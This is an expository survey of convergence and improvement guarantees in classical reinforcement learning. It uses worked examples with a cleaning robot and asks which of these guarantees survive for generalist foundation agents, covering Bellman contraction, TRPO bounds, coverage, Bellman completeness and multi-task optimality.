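# Theoretical guarantees for policy optimisation in foundation agents, compared with classical reinforcement learning

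## What does classical reinforcement learning guarantee?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The system learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy optimisation is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Researchers have traditionally trained a separate policy from scratch for each task, such as playing Go or making a robot walk. They have proved that the search succeeds for the simpler versions of this single-task problem.

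Developers of a foundation agent pretrain one policy on broad data, then adapt it to many tasks by prompting, fine-tuning or further RL. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that such agents will replace task-by-task training. They listed three features of a foundation agent: a single way of representing the states, actions and rewards of very different tasks, a single policy interface across domains, and interactive decision-making in physical and virtual worlds. They acknowledged that none of the systems they listed fully met this description. One of these systems was Gato, a network of 1.18 billion parameters that learned by imitation to play Atari games, control a robot arm and answer questions about images. A large language model may be part of a foundation agent, but they do not count an agent that handles only language tasks as a foundation agent.

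In the same paper, Liu and colleagues wrote that traditional RL rests on guarantees such as the Bellman optimality update, whereas the optimisation of a generalist policy "still lacks a solid theoretical foundation". They thought this mattered in practice because a deployed agent's decisions change the real world, and they sketched some remedies from neighbouring fields. They made the claim in a couple of sentences, without surveying existing theorems. Judging it requires knowing what the classical guarantees are and what assumptions they depend on.

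### A task as a Markov decision process

Suppose a cleaning robot's battery is either Charged or Low. When the battery is Charged, the robot cleans, earns 1 point an hour, and has an even chance of ending the hour Low. When the battery is Low, the robot can either keep running at reduced power, which earns half a point and leaves the battery Low, or recharge, which earns nothing and makes the battery Charged again.

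This is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state contains all the information that matters for the future. For example, the chance that the battery runs down this hour does not depend on how long ago the robot charged it. The discount factor sets the weight of later rewards: a point t hours from now is worth γ^t points now. At γ = 0.9, a point 22 hours away is worth about a tenth of a point now.

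The value function of a policy π is the expected discounted reward from each state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ is how much better that action is than the policy's average action in that state.

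At γ = 0.9, a robot that always limps on has a value of 5 in the Low state and 5.91 in the Charged state. A robot that always recharges has values of 6.21 and 6.90, so recharging is optimal. Below γ = 2/3, the half-point of reward lost by recharging outweighs the later gains, and limping on becomes optimal. Whether a policy is optimal therefore depends on both the reward function and γ.

### The Bellman equation and why its update converges

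With two states one can work out every policy and compare. Larger problems need something better, and the standard tool is the Bellman optimality equation, which the best achievable value V* satisfies in every state:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{*}(s')\big]$$

The best value of a state, V*, is the maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted best value of whatever state follows. V* appears on both sides of this equation, so the equation does not give it directly. Value iteration starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats.

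Starting from zero, the robot's values for Charged and Low are (1, 0.5) after one sweep, (1.68, 0.95) after two and (2.18, 1.51) after three. In the Low state, limping on has the higher value in the first two sweeps, and recharging does from the third onwards. The choice of action is already right after three sweeps, although the values are still far from the optimal 6.90 and 6.21.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a Princeton dissertation, sets out the standard short proof that this process must converge. Let V₁ and V₂ be any two guesses, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state.

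1. Fix a state and an action, and compute the bracketed look-ahead under each guess. The rewards are identical and cancel. What remains is γ times a weighted average of the gaps V₁(s′) − V₂(s′).
2. No gap is larger than d in size, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest thing it averages. The two look-aheads therefore differ by at most γd.
3. Now take the best action under each guess. If two lists of numbers differ by at most γd entry by entry, their maxima also differ by at most γd.
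4. This holds in every state, so the largest gap after the update is at most γd.

Such an update is a contraction with factor γ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting guess. Here the fixed point is V*. Setting V₂ = V* shows that each sweep multiplies the worst-case error by at most γ.

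If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so a first guess of zero is off by at most 10. After n sweeps the error is at most 10 × 0.9^n, which first drops below 0.01 at n = 66. Sixty-six sweeps are therefore enough for the two-state robot or for a problem with a billion states. At γ = 0.99 the initial error can be 100, and guaranteeing the same accuracy takes 917 sweeps.

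This guarantee is strong because it holds from any starting point and gives an explicit convergence rate. However, it requires known transition probabilities and a visit to every state in each sweep, and these conditions are rarely met.

### Learning the values from experience

Q-learning removes the first of those needs. The algorithm keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it moves that one entry part of the way towards a new target:

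$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The target is a random sample of the Bellman right-hand side. The update moves the table towards the fixed point on average, as value iteration does, but each sample is noisy.

Ding states the convergence theorem for a finite discounted MDP with bounded rewards. The table converges to the optimal Q* with probability 1 if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step sizes α for each pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The first part of the step-size condition lets the estimates move as far as necessary, and the second makes the noise die away. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both parts, but a constant step size fails the second.

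The visiting condition matters because a robot that never recharges when its battery is Low collects no samples of recharging in that state, so its estimate for that action stays wherever the programmer set it. The theorem also gives no guarantee after a finite number of visits, so it doesn't establish how long convergence takes.

The Harvard course notes *Policy Gradient Methods* state that methods of this kind have strong convergence guarantees when the states fit in a table. For continuous states, such as positions and velocities, the notes use function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula or neural network, and add techniques such as experience replay and target networks to keep training stable.

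### Improving a policy without making it worse

Other algorithms work on the policy directly, and their theory rests on an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Write η(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy from the start, and ρ for the discounted number of visits it makes to each state. Then for any old policy π and new policy π′:

$$\eta(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_{\pi}(s,a)$$

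The new policy's gain over the old one is the sum of the old policy's advantages over the states that the *new* policy visits. For example, if the old policy is for the robot to always limp on, the advantage of recharging in the Low state is 0.9 × 5.91 − 5 ≈ 0.318. A robot that starts in the Low state and always recharges there makes 3.79 discounted visits to that state. Multiplying the two gives 1.21, which equals the gain in value from 5 to 6.21.

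If the new policy's expected advantage is zero or more in every state, no term in the sum is negative, so the return cannot fall. This is the classical policy improvement result. Policy iteration meets the condition by choosing the action with the largest advantage in each state. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so a sequence of strict improvements must
 end, and it ends at an optimal policy.

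The theorem requires exact advantages in every state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, point out that when advantages are estimated, some states will almost unavoidably have a negative expected advantage. The identity also depends on how often the new policy visits each state, and that policy has not been run yet. The usual solution is a surrogate, L, which has the same form but uses the old policy's visits. L agrees with the true return to first order, so a small enough step that raises L also raises the return, but this does not determine how small the step must be.

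Kakade and Langford answered this for one kind of update, conservative policy iteration, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and an improved one with probability α. They proved that the true return falls short of L by at most a constant times α². Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies:

$$\eta(\pi') \;\ge\; L_{\pi}(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma\,\alpha^2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

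Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. In one of the two proofs, the policies run side by side with linked random numbers, so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step, and the two runs stay together longer when α is smaller.

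They then restate the bound with the KL divergence, another measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence from p to q is zero when the two are identical, and it grows without limit as the probability of an action common under p approaches zero under q. It is not symmetric: it is 0.51 when p is a 50/50 choice and q is a 90/10 choice, and 0.37 when they are swapped. The squared total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so the bound still holds if α² is replaced by the largest KL divergence in any state. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) cites the sharper form, Pinsker's inequality, which limits the squared distance to half the KL divergence and so halves the penalty.

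Monotonic improvement follows because the surrogate minus the penalty is never above the true return and equals it at the current policy. Any new policy that raises this lower bound must therefore raise the true return by at least as much. If this step is repeated with exact advantages, the true return never decreases.

When used to choose a step size, the bound favours a very small change to the limping robot's policy. The current policy never recharges, and a robot that starts in Low spends all 10 of its discounted hours there. If the new policy recharges with probability α, the surrogate gain is 3.18α and the penalty is about 114.5α². The difference is largest at α = 1/72, which means recharging about 1.4% of the time. The guaranteed gain is then 0.022 points, whereas recharging every time would gain 1.21.

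Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, and the algorithm they ran, TRPO, departs from the theorem in several ways. It limits the KL divergence to a fixed size δ instead of penalising it, averages the divergence over visited states instead of taking the worst state, and estimates the advantages from samples. They report that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement" in experiments on simulated locomotion and Atari games, but the theorem does not cover this result.

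Later work restored part of the guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) contains a bound that penalises the average divergence, along with a limit on how much a single TRPO step can reduce performance. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) also gives a worst-case limit, which depends on δ. These limits are weaker than a guarantee of improvement, but they apply to algorithms closer to those used in practice. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still start their analyses of language-model training from the original inequality.

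### When gradient ascent finds the best policy

A method that never makes a policy worse can still get stuck at a poor one. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. For a long time, they were guaranteed only that the gradient would shrink to zero, which can happen at a poor policy as well as at the best one. General theory ensures no more than this because the return is not a concave function of the parameters.

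*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in the tabular case, plain gradient ascent on a softmax policy converges to the optimal value in every state. The policy has one parameter for each pair of state and action, and the softmax function turns these parameters into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one within each state. The proof assumes exact gradients, a starting distribution μ that gives every state some probability, and a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, which is 0.000125 at γ = 0.9.

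The gradient formula shows why the second condition is included. For each parameter, the gradient is proportional to the product of how often the policy visits the state, how likely it is to take the action, and the action's advantage. Even an excellent action therefore produces almost no gradient if the policy almost never reaches the state.

Agarwal and colleagues quantify this with a chain of states in which the only reward is at the far end. Each state before the end offers four actions, and the policy takes the correct one with probability below a quarter. For a chain of about 1,000 states, they show that the size of the gradient is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the policy is at least 125 points short of the optimum. The gradient is exact, so its small size is not due to sampling noise, and an algorithm that stops when the gradient is tiny would stop immediately.

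The distribution mismatch coefficient measures this difficulty. It is the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state and the probability that training starts there. For a cleaning robot that goes to work with a Low battery, the coefficient is 1.24 if half the training runs start in each state. It rises to 62 if only one run in a hundred starts Charged, and it is infinite if none do. The coefficient is the simplest example of what RL theorists call coverage, which is how well the data or the starting point includes what a good policy would do.

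The convergence theorem for plain gradient ascent gives no rate, and Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the method can be exponentially slow in the number of states. By adding a term that keeps every probability away from zero, they obtained a bound that is polynomial in all the relevant quantities. But for the two-state robot at γ = 0.9, with an error of 0.1 and an even start, that bound is still roughly 800 billion iterations. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by the local geometry of the policy, needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations to come within ε of the optimum, or 2,000 for the same robot. This bound does not depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the mismatch coefficient.

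However, this guarantee requires exact advantages for every state. When Agarwal and colleagues replace the tabular policy with a restricted class of policies and estimate the advantages from samples, the bound again depends on coverage and includes an error term that more iterations do not remove.

### Separate guarantees

Value iteration, Q-learning and softmax policy gradient all converge to an optimal policy in the limit, but of the results stated above, only the one for value iteration gives a rate of convergence.

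The number of iterations an algorithm needs also differs from its sample complexity, which is the number of interactions with the environment that learning requires. A step with an exact gradient counts as one iteration, however much data it would take to estimate that gradient. The usual formal goal for sample complexity is "probably approximately correct" learning. The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* uses a version in which the learner must return, with probability at least 0.99, a policy within ε of the best in a given class. Under a good guarantee, the number of samples grows only polynomially with the horizon, the number of actions, 1/ε and the logarithm of the size of the class.

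Monotonic improvement is independent of all of these. A policy that never changes satisfies it, while an algorithm that is certain to find the optimum eventually may pass through very bad policies first, which matters a lot if it is learning on a real machine.

Safety and robustness require separate theorems. A safety guarantee limits some harm, such as collisions. If the reward doesn't reflect that harm, an optimal policy can exceed the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* therefore uses constrained MDPs, in which the policy must maximise reward while keeping separate costs below set limits. A robustness guarantee covers performance when the environment in use differs from the training environment. None of the convergence results above provides this, because each applies to a single fixed set of transition probabilities.

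### What the theorems assume

The first shared assumption is that the state is Markov. If the robot's sensor could not distinguish Charged from Low, the value of recharging would depend on earlier events, and a Bellman equation over sensor readings would be incorrect.

The second assumption is that the reward function and discount factor are fixed. If either changes, the Bellman operator is still a contraction, but its fixed point, V*, is different.

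The third condition is coverage, which each theorem needs in a different form. Value iteration must sweep through all states, Q-learning must visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and softmax policy gradient must start in every state with positive probability. For larger problems, theorists measure coverage with ratios. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* defines the concentrability coefficient as the largest ratio, over all policies in the class and all states, of how often the policy reaches the state to how often the data distribution does. Coverability is the value of that coefficient for the best possible data distribution, which the learner need not know. Without such a condition, the amount of exploration needed can grow quickly. A binary tree of depth 30 with a reward at one unknown leaf has about a billion paths, and in the worst case a learner has to try a large share of them.

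The last requirement is a table, or a function class that behaves as well as one. A table can hold any value function, so it can represent the result of every Bellman update exactly. A formula or a network with limited capacity may be unable to do so, and the errors then accumulate. For approximate value iteration, the bound that Agarwal and colleagues cite multiplies the worst fitting error by 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the fitted values can lower the return by a full point.

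Theorists usually deal with this by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* rightly calls this assumption strange. Adding a single function to a class can make it lose the property, yet in practice nobody expects a larger network to break an algorithm. The post describes it as an open problem whether value-based learning can work without completeness when coverability holds and the class contains the optimal Q-function. A partial answer is known for methods that search a class of policies directly. No algorithm can learn efficiently with every policy class, even when it can start its runs from a distribution that covers the state space well.

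## Which assumptions of the Bellman guarantees fail for a generalist policy?

The Markov assumption fails when a generalist policy observes only part of its environment. Enlarging the state can restore the assumption, but the state space then becomes far too large for a table. A neural network has to replace the table, and pretraining does not ensure that the network and data meet the conditions the proofs then require.

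### Histories as states

A household robot cannot see behind a closed door, and a software agent cannot see inside files it has not opened. Their observations at any one moment are therefore not Markov states. The standard fix is to treat the whole history of observations and actions as the state. Suppose the cleaning robot can see neither its battery level nor its points, but remembers that it last recharged three hours ago and has cleaned ever since. The battery had an even chance of running down in each hour, so it is still Charged with probability 1/8. The history contains everything the robot could use to predict what happens next, even though it does not reveal the true state. The Bellman equation therefore holds exactly over histories, and its update is still a contraction.

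The difficulty is the number of histories. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699. At γ = 0.9, value iteration still needs only 66 sweeps, but each sweep must update every one of these histories. Q-learning must visit each of them infinitely often, whereas a corpus of 100 trillion tokens contains at most 10^14 distinct 1,000-token sequences.

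*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) gives a bound for a learner that must find a nearly best policy in a class Π. For some classes, the learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\; |\Pi|,\; SA\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps, S the number of states and |Π| the number of policies. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, match each term to a simple method. Taking random actions and reweighting the results costs A^H samples, trying every policy costs |Π|, and filling in a table costs SA. For an agent that writes 1,000 tokens, A^H is again about 10^4,699, and the table is no smaller. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, so trying every policy is even worse.

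This bound implies that a useful guarantee must rely on further structure, such as similar histories having similar values. Real language tasks may not be as hard as the bound suggests.

### Divergence without a table

A network can exploit such structure because its states share parameters, so experience in one state changes the estimates for others. But sharing parameters can also make value iteration diverge, as in a well-known example with two states. State 1 always leads to State 2, which always leads back to itself. There are no choices and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The estimated value is a weight w times a feature, which is 1 in State 1 and 2 in State 2. The estimates are therefore w and 2w, which are exactly right when w = 0.

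Each sweep computes the Bellman targets and then fits a new weight w′ to them:

1. Both states lead to State 2, so the target for both is 2γw.
2. Least squares chooses the w′ that minimises (w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)².
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, so w′ = (6γ/5)w.

The weight grows whenever γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 1.08, and a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 sweeps. In a table with the same starting values, both estimates would fall below 0.0001.

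The Bellman update is still a contraction here and reduces the largest error from 2w to 2γw. The fit then multiplies that error by 1.2, and the convergence proof for tables has no fitting step.

Whether the weight converges also depends on how often each state appears in the data. The fit above weights the two states equally, but a long run of this process spends nearly all its time in State 2. If a share p of the samples comes from State 1, the multiplier becomes γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p). At γ = 0.9, the multiplier is below 1 whenever p is below 1/3, so the weight converges.

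Temporal-difference learning moves value estimates towards sampled Bellman targets. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) showed that, with linear estimates, the method converges if states appear in the data with the long-run frequencies of the process itself. It can diverge if the frequencies come from another source, as they do in pretraining data, where the mix of situations depends on what people happened to write or record.

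### Realisability and Bellman completeness

To rule out such failures, theorists place conditions on the class of functions that the learner can fit. A class is realisable if it contains the optimal value function. Bellman completeness, the closure condition from the previous section, is stronger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a complete class must represent every intermediate target as well as the final answer. The class in the two-state example is realisable because w = 0 gives the optimal value function. But it is not complete, because the update turns the estimates (w, 2w) into (2γw, 2γw), which the class can represent only when w = 0.

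The same example shows why adding functions can destroy completeness. A class that contains only the zero function is complete, because zero updates to zero. If we add the function (1, 2), the class is still realisable but no longer complete, because the update of (1, 2) is (2γ, 2γ), which is outside the class. Adding (2γ, 2γ) does not restore completeness, because that function updates to (2γ², 2γ²), and each update we add requires another. A larger network can represent more targets, but completeness also requires it to represent the updates of more functions.

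Completeness also depends on the task, as *An Incomplete Theory for RL* points out. If State 2 gave one point per step, the zero function would update to (0, 1), so even the class with a single function would not be complete. A generalist would therefore need a class that is complete for every task it might face. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one can rarely verify completeness in advance even for a single task.

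Theorists put up with this assumption because it removes the number of states from the bound. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analysed fitted Q-iteration, which learns from a fixed dataset. The algorithm computes the target r + γ max Q for every recorded step, fits a function to the targets by least squares, and repeats. If the class F is complete, then with probability at least 1 − δ the resulting policy comes within a fraction ε of the maximum possible return, given a number of samples of order

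$$n = O\!\left(\frac{C \,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}\right)$$

Here C measures coverage. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln|F| is about 11 billion. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives roughly 10^16 × C samples, ignoring constants. That is still impractical, but far smaller than 10^4,699.

Enough data also does not guarantee that a computer can find the policy in reasonable time. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) describes an apparent gap between what the data allows and what can be computed efficiently, even for linear functions.

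### Lower bounds for good representations

Pretraining does not remove the need for completeness. A large pretrained network turns raw input into features, and a simple function of those features may predict values or good actions accurately, but the existence of such a function does not guarantee efficient learning.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that good features are not enough in general. Even if a linear function of d features approximates each policy's action values with an error of order √(H/d), a learner may need a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. With 100 steps and 10,000 features, that error is about a tenth of the maximum return, ignoring constants. They also proved that exponentially many trajectories may be necessary even if a linear function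 of the features picks out the optimal action perfectly and by a clear margin.

Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to distribution mismatch. The learner could fit the values well on any fixed distribution of states, but it does not know on which distribution its errors must be small. Ordinary exploration is not the cause, because both results hold in deterministic environments whose transitions the learner already knows. The bounds also apply to classes of neural networks that contain linear functions.

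Du and colleagues left open whether an exactly linear optimal value function would be enough. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that it is not. Even a planner that can query a simulator at any state and action needs a number of queries exponential in either the number of features or the horizon. In the paper's construction, each state offers a huge number of actions with nearly orthogonal feature vectors. The unknown parameter vector equals one of them, so one action is better and the rest look nearly identical. Only the last step gives random rewards, and the right action's advantage there is exponentially small.

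Weisz and colleagues also cite results showing that a polynomial number of simulator queries can suffice if the features represent the action values of *every* policy well, not just those of the optimal one.

These theorems describe the worst case, so they do not show that a particular pretrained model's features will fail on a particular task. However, Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not unusual, because almost every feature extractor has some hard task of this kind. Good features can be part of a guarantee, but the proof also needs a further assumption about the task or the data.

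### Why broad data do not ensure coverage

The constant C in the bound for fitted Q-iteration is the concentrability coefficient from the previous section. Here it is defined over state-action pairs, and it is the largest ratio over all possible policies, including bad ones.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates the consequence with a two-armed slot machine where 99% of the data come from the good arm. Finding a good policy is easy, yet C is 100, because a policy that always pulls the bad arm chooses it 100 times as often as it appears in the data. If an agent makes ten such choices in a row and its state includes the earlier ones, C rises to 100^10, or 10^20.

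A broad corpus covers many subjects, but concentrability depends on whether it contains the alternative actions in each situation. Millions of recordings of people pouring water may include very few attempts to pour from an upside-down jug. A policy that attempts this has a very large concentrability ratio, or an infinite one if no recording contains such an attempt.

Careful data collection cannot always fix this. Chen and Jiang proved that if the dynamics are unrestricted, a polynomial number of samples is not enough to learn from, even with the most favourable data distribution. In the earlier binary tree of depth 30, for example, any data distribution must give some leaf a probability of less than one in a billion. Some policy reaches that leaf every time, so C is above a billion.

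Adding more varied data can even make the problem harder. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied learning from a fixed dataset with C at most 16 and only two candidate value functions, which include the true action-value function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples, which would be about 10^1,566 if S were the number of histories above. The cause is what they call over-coverage. The data include states that no policy can reach, and these create spurious correlations with the states that matter. They also proved a related bound for data that real policies generated. A pretraining corpus also contains many situations that cannot arise in a given task, but the theorem does not show that such data harm pretrained models in practice.

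A weaker form of coverage, in which the data need to cover only one good policy, looks more realistic. Pessimistic algorithms, which avoid actions whose value is uncertain given the data, require no broader coverage than this. However, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) showed in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that this coverage is insufficient even when the function class is both realisable and Bellman complete.

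In the example, two opening actions lead through a large set of intermediate states to either side A or side B. The data include the winning final action for side B but not for side A. Both sides have the same value if the right final action is taken, so the value functions do not reveal which opening leads to B. The learner could infer this from a small difference Δ in the rewards of the opening actions, but detecting it takes about 1/Δ² samples. It could also match two separate records of the same intermediate state, one linking it to an opening and the other to a side, but such a match is unlikely when there are many intermediate states.

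The learner thus has nearly complete information about the values but still cannot identify which policy is safe to use. Positive results do hold under extra conditions. One set combines a penalty for departing from a reference policy with assumptions that let the learner estimate values accurately.

### Had deep reinforcement learning already lost these guarantees?

The tabular theorems stopped applying before foundation agents, when deep RL began using neural networks to represent values or policies. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games, is an example. Chen and Jiang describe it as an approximate version of fitted Q-iteration with a neural network, under certain training conditions. Fitted Q-iteration can oscillate forever without settling on a value function.

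The objection is largely right. The contrast Liu, Lou and colleagues drew with traditional RL fits tabular RL much better than the deep RL of the preceding decade. There is also no proof that realisability and completeness hold for a network trained on one Atari game.

Pretraining does change the source of the data, however. DQN learns from its own play in the game it has to master. If it overestimates an action, it tends to take that action, and the rewards then correct the estimate. This keeps moving the data towards states that the current policy reaches, though it does not guarantee convergence. A model gets no such correction while it is pretrained on a fixed corpus.

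The training objective is different too. DQN's update has a tabular version, Q-learning, that provably converges to the optimal policy. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict recorded actions, uses no rewards. Even with a perfect table and unlimited data, it would reproduce the behaviour of the people or programs that generated the data, however good or bad they were. Its lack of an optimality guarantee therefore comes from the objective, since the guarantee is missing even in the tabular case.

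Testing is also a weaker substitute for proof when the policy is a generalist. A developer can measure an Atari agent's score over thousands of runs of its one game, but nobody can test a generalist this way on every task that users may give it.

Pretraining can improve coverage at the start of RL. In the chain of about 1,000 states from the previous section, the gradient almost vanished because the initial policy hardly ever reached the reward. A pretrained policy that took the correct action 99.9% of the time would go straight to the end in about 37% of its attempts. Deep RL from random weights has no comparable advantage, but the general theory doesn't guarantee that pretraining produces such a policy for a new task.

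### Competing with the best policy in the class

One might also drop the realisability assumption and accept a weaker guarantee. In agnostic policy learning, the learner has to come within ε of the best policy in its class, whether or not that policy is optimal for the task. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, call the usual setup with neural-network policies "inherently agnostic", because nothing ensures that the network can express an optimal policy.

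Starting from a class of policies also requires the weakest assumption. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that choosing the greedy action under each value function turns any class of value functions into a class of policies no larger than the original. The reverse conversion is not generally possible.

With no further assumptions, the learner's sample complexity still scales with the minimum of A^H, |Π| and SA. Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked whether better access to the environment could lower it. They first gave the learner a simulator it could query at any state and action, and a policy class closed under policy improvement. A good exploratory distribution existed, but the learner did not know it. Deterministic learners that must return a policy from the class still needed a number of samples exponential in the horizon, which supports the old saying that policy learning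 methods cannot explore.

They then let the learner start its runs from a distribution with good coverage, but no longer assumed closure under policy improvement. The learner still needed exponentially many samples. The proof uses a combination lock, in which only one sequence of actions leads to the reward and observations almost never repeat. A quarter of the starting states are on the right path, half are dead ends with coin-flip rewards, and a quarter are unreachable copies of the right path with the final reward reversed. The correct sequence earns 1 on the right path, 0 on the copies and an average of one half in the dead ends, so its overall average is one half. Every other fixed sequence has the same average, so the learner can't tell from the results which is correct.

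Efficient learning is possible in Block MDPs when the learner can both start from a good distribution and return to any state it has already seen. In a Block MDP, a small number of hidden states generate possibly infinitely many observations, and each observation comes from only one hidden state. The theorem also requires a stronger form of coverage. The number of samples is polynomial in the number of hidden states and the logarithm of |Π|, among other quantities, and does not depend on the number of observations. Returning to an earlier state is often possible in software, where a developer can restore a saved copy of the environment, but not for a robot that has dropped a glass.

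Sherman and colleagues instead make an assumption about the shape of the objective. Let V be the expected cost of a policy, so that lower is better. Their condition, variational gradient dominance, holds if every policy π in the class satisfies

$$V(\pi) - \min_{\pi^\star \in \Pi} V(\pi^\star) \;\le\; \nu \max_{\tilde\pi \in \Pi} \langle \nabla V(\pi),\, \pi - \tilde\pi \rangle + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}}$$

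The left side is how much worse π is than the best policy in the class. The right side is a constant ν times the steepest improvement available within the class, plus an error term. If the objective is flat at π, then π must be nearly as good as the best policy in the class. This rules out a plateau like the one in the 1,000-state chain unless ν is very large. The condition is strictly weaker than the usual assumptions of completeness and coverage together, and it can hold even when the class contains no optimal policy.

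Under this condition, they obtained polynomial sample bounds for three algorithms, assuming that the class is convex. Convexity means that averaging the action probabilities of any two policies gives another policy in the class, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. Their analysis of conservative policy iteration can do without convexity, but the algorithm has to keep a separate network in memory for every iteration. After K iterations, its error is of order

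$$\frac{\nu^2}{K} + \nu\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}}$$

where ε is the error in fitting the values. More iterations reduce only the first term.

Unlike completeness, ν can be measured to some extent, and Sherman and colleagues found reasonable values in several standard RL environments. However, the condition refers to a particular value function, and a generalist policy has a different one for each task, so a good ν on one task is no evidence of a good ν on another.

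## What would "optimal" mean for an agent with many tasks?

Each Bellman equation contains one reward function, and its solution is optimal for that reward. Suppose two people own identical cleaning robots. The first values an hour at reduced power at half a point, as before, and the second, who likes the quiet, values it at 0.7 points. At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts Low and always keeps working at reduced power is worth 5 points to the first owner and 7 to the second. One that always recharges instead is worth 6.21 points to either, so no rule based only on the battery level is optimal for both owners.

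The conflict disappears if the robot also receives the owner's identity as an input. Owner and battery level then form the state of a larger MDP, whose Bellman equation splits into one equation per owner. A single policy can then be optimal in every task, although the agent has to learn a solution for each one. If the agent must act before it knows the task, its developer has to decide how much a loss in one task counts against a gain in another.

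Pretraining doesn't determine what "optimal" means. Liu and colleagues list eleven pretraining losses for decision-making models, and none measures the reward that the model's own choices would earn. Suppose 60% of the people in a dataset chose a door with 1 point behind it and 40% chose an empty one. The policy with the lowest behaviour-cloning loss copies those proportions and earns 0.6 points on average. Always choosing the door with the point earns 1, but the behaviour-cloning loss is then infinite because the policy gives zero probability to the empty door, which some people chose.

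### Best average or smallest worst-case regret

Suppose an agent faces Task 1 with probability 0.7 and Task 2 with probability 0.3, and must choose one of three actions without knowing which task it has. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than the best action for that task would have given.

| Action | Reward in Task 1 | Reward in Task 2 | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
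| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A has the best average and C has the smallest worst-case regret. Neither is optimal in every task, because A earns nothing in Task 2 and C is not the best action in either task. An agent that knew the task would earn 1 every time.

A policy is Bayes-optimal for a task distribution if it maximises the average

$$\sum_i p_i V_i^{\pi}$$

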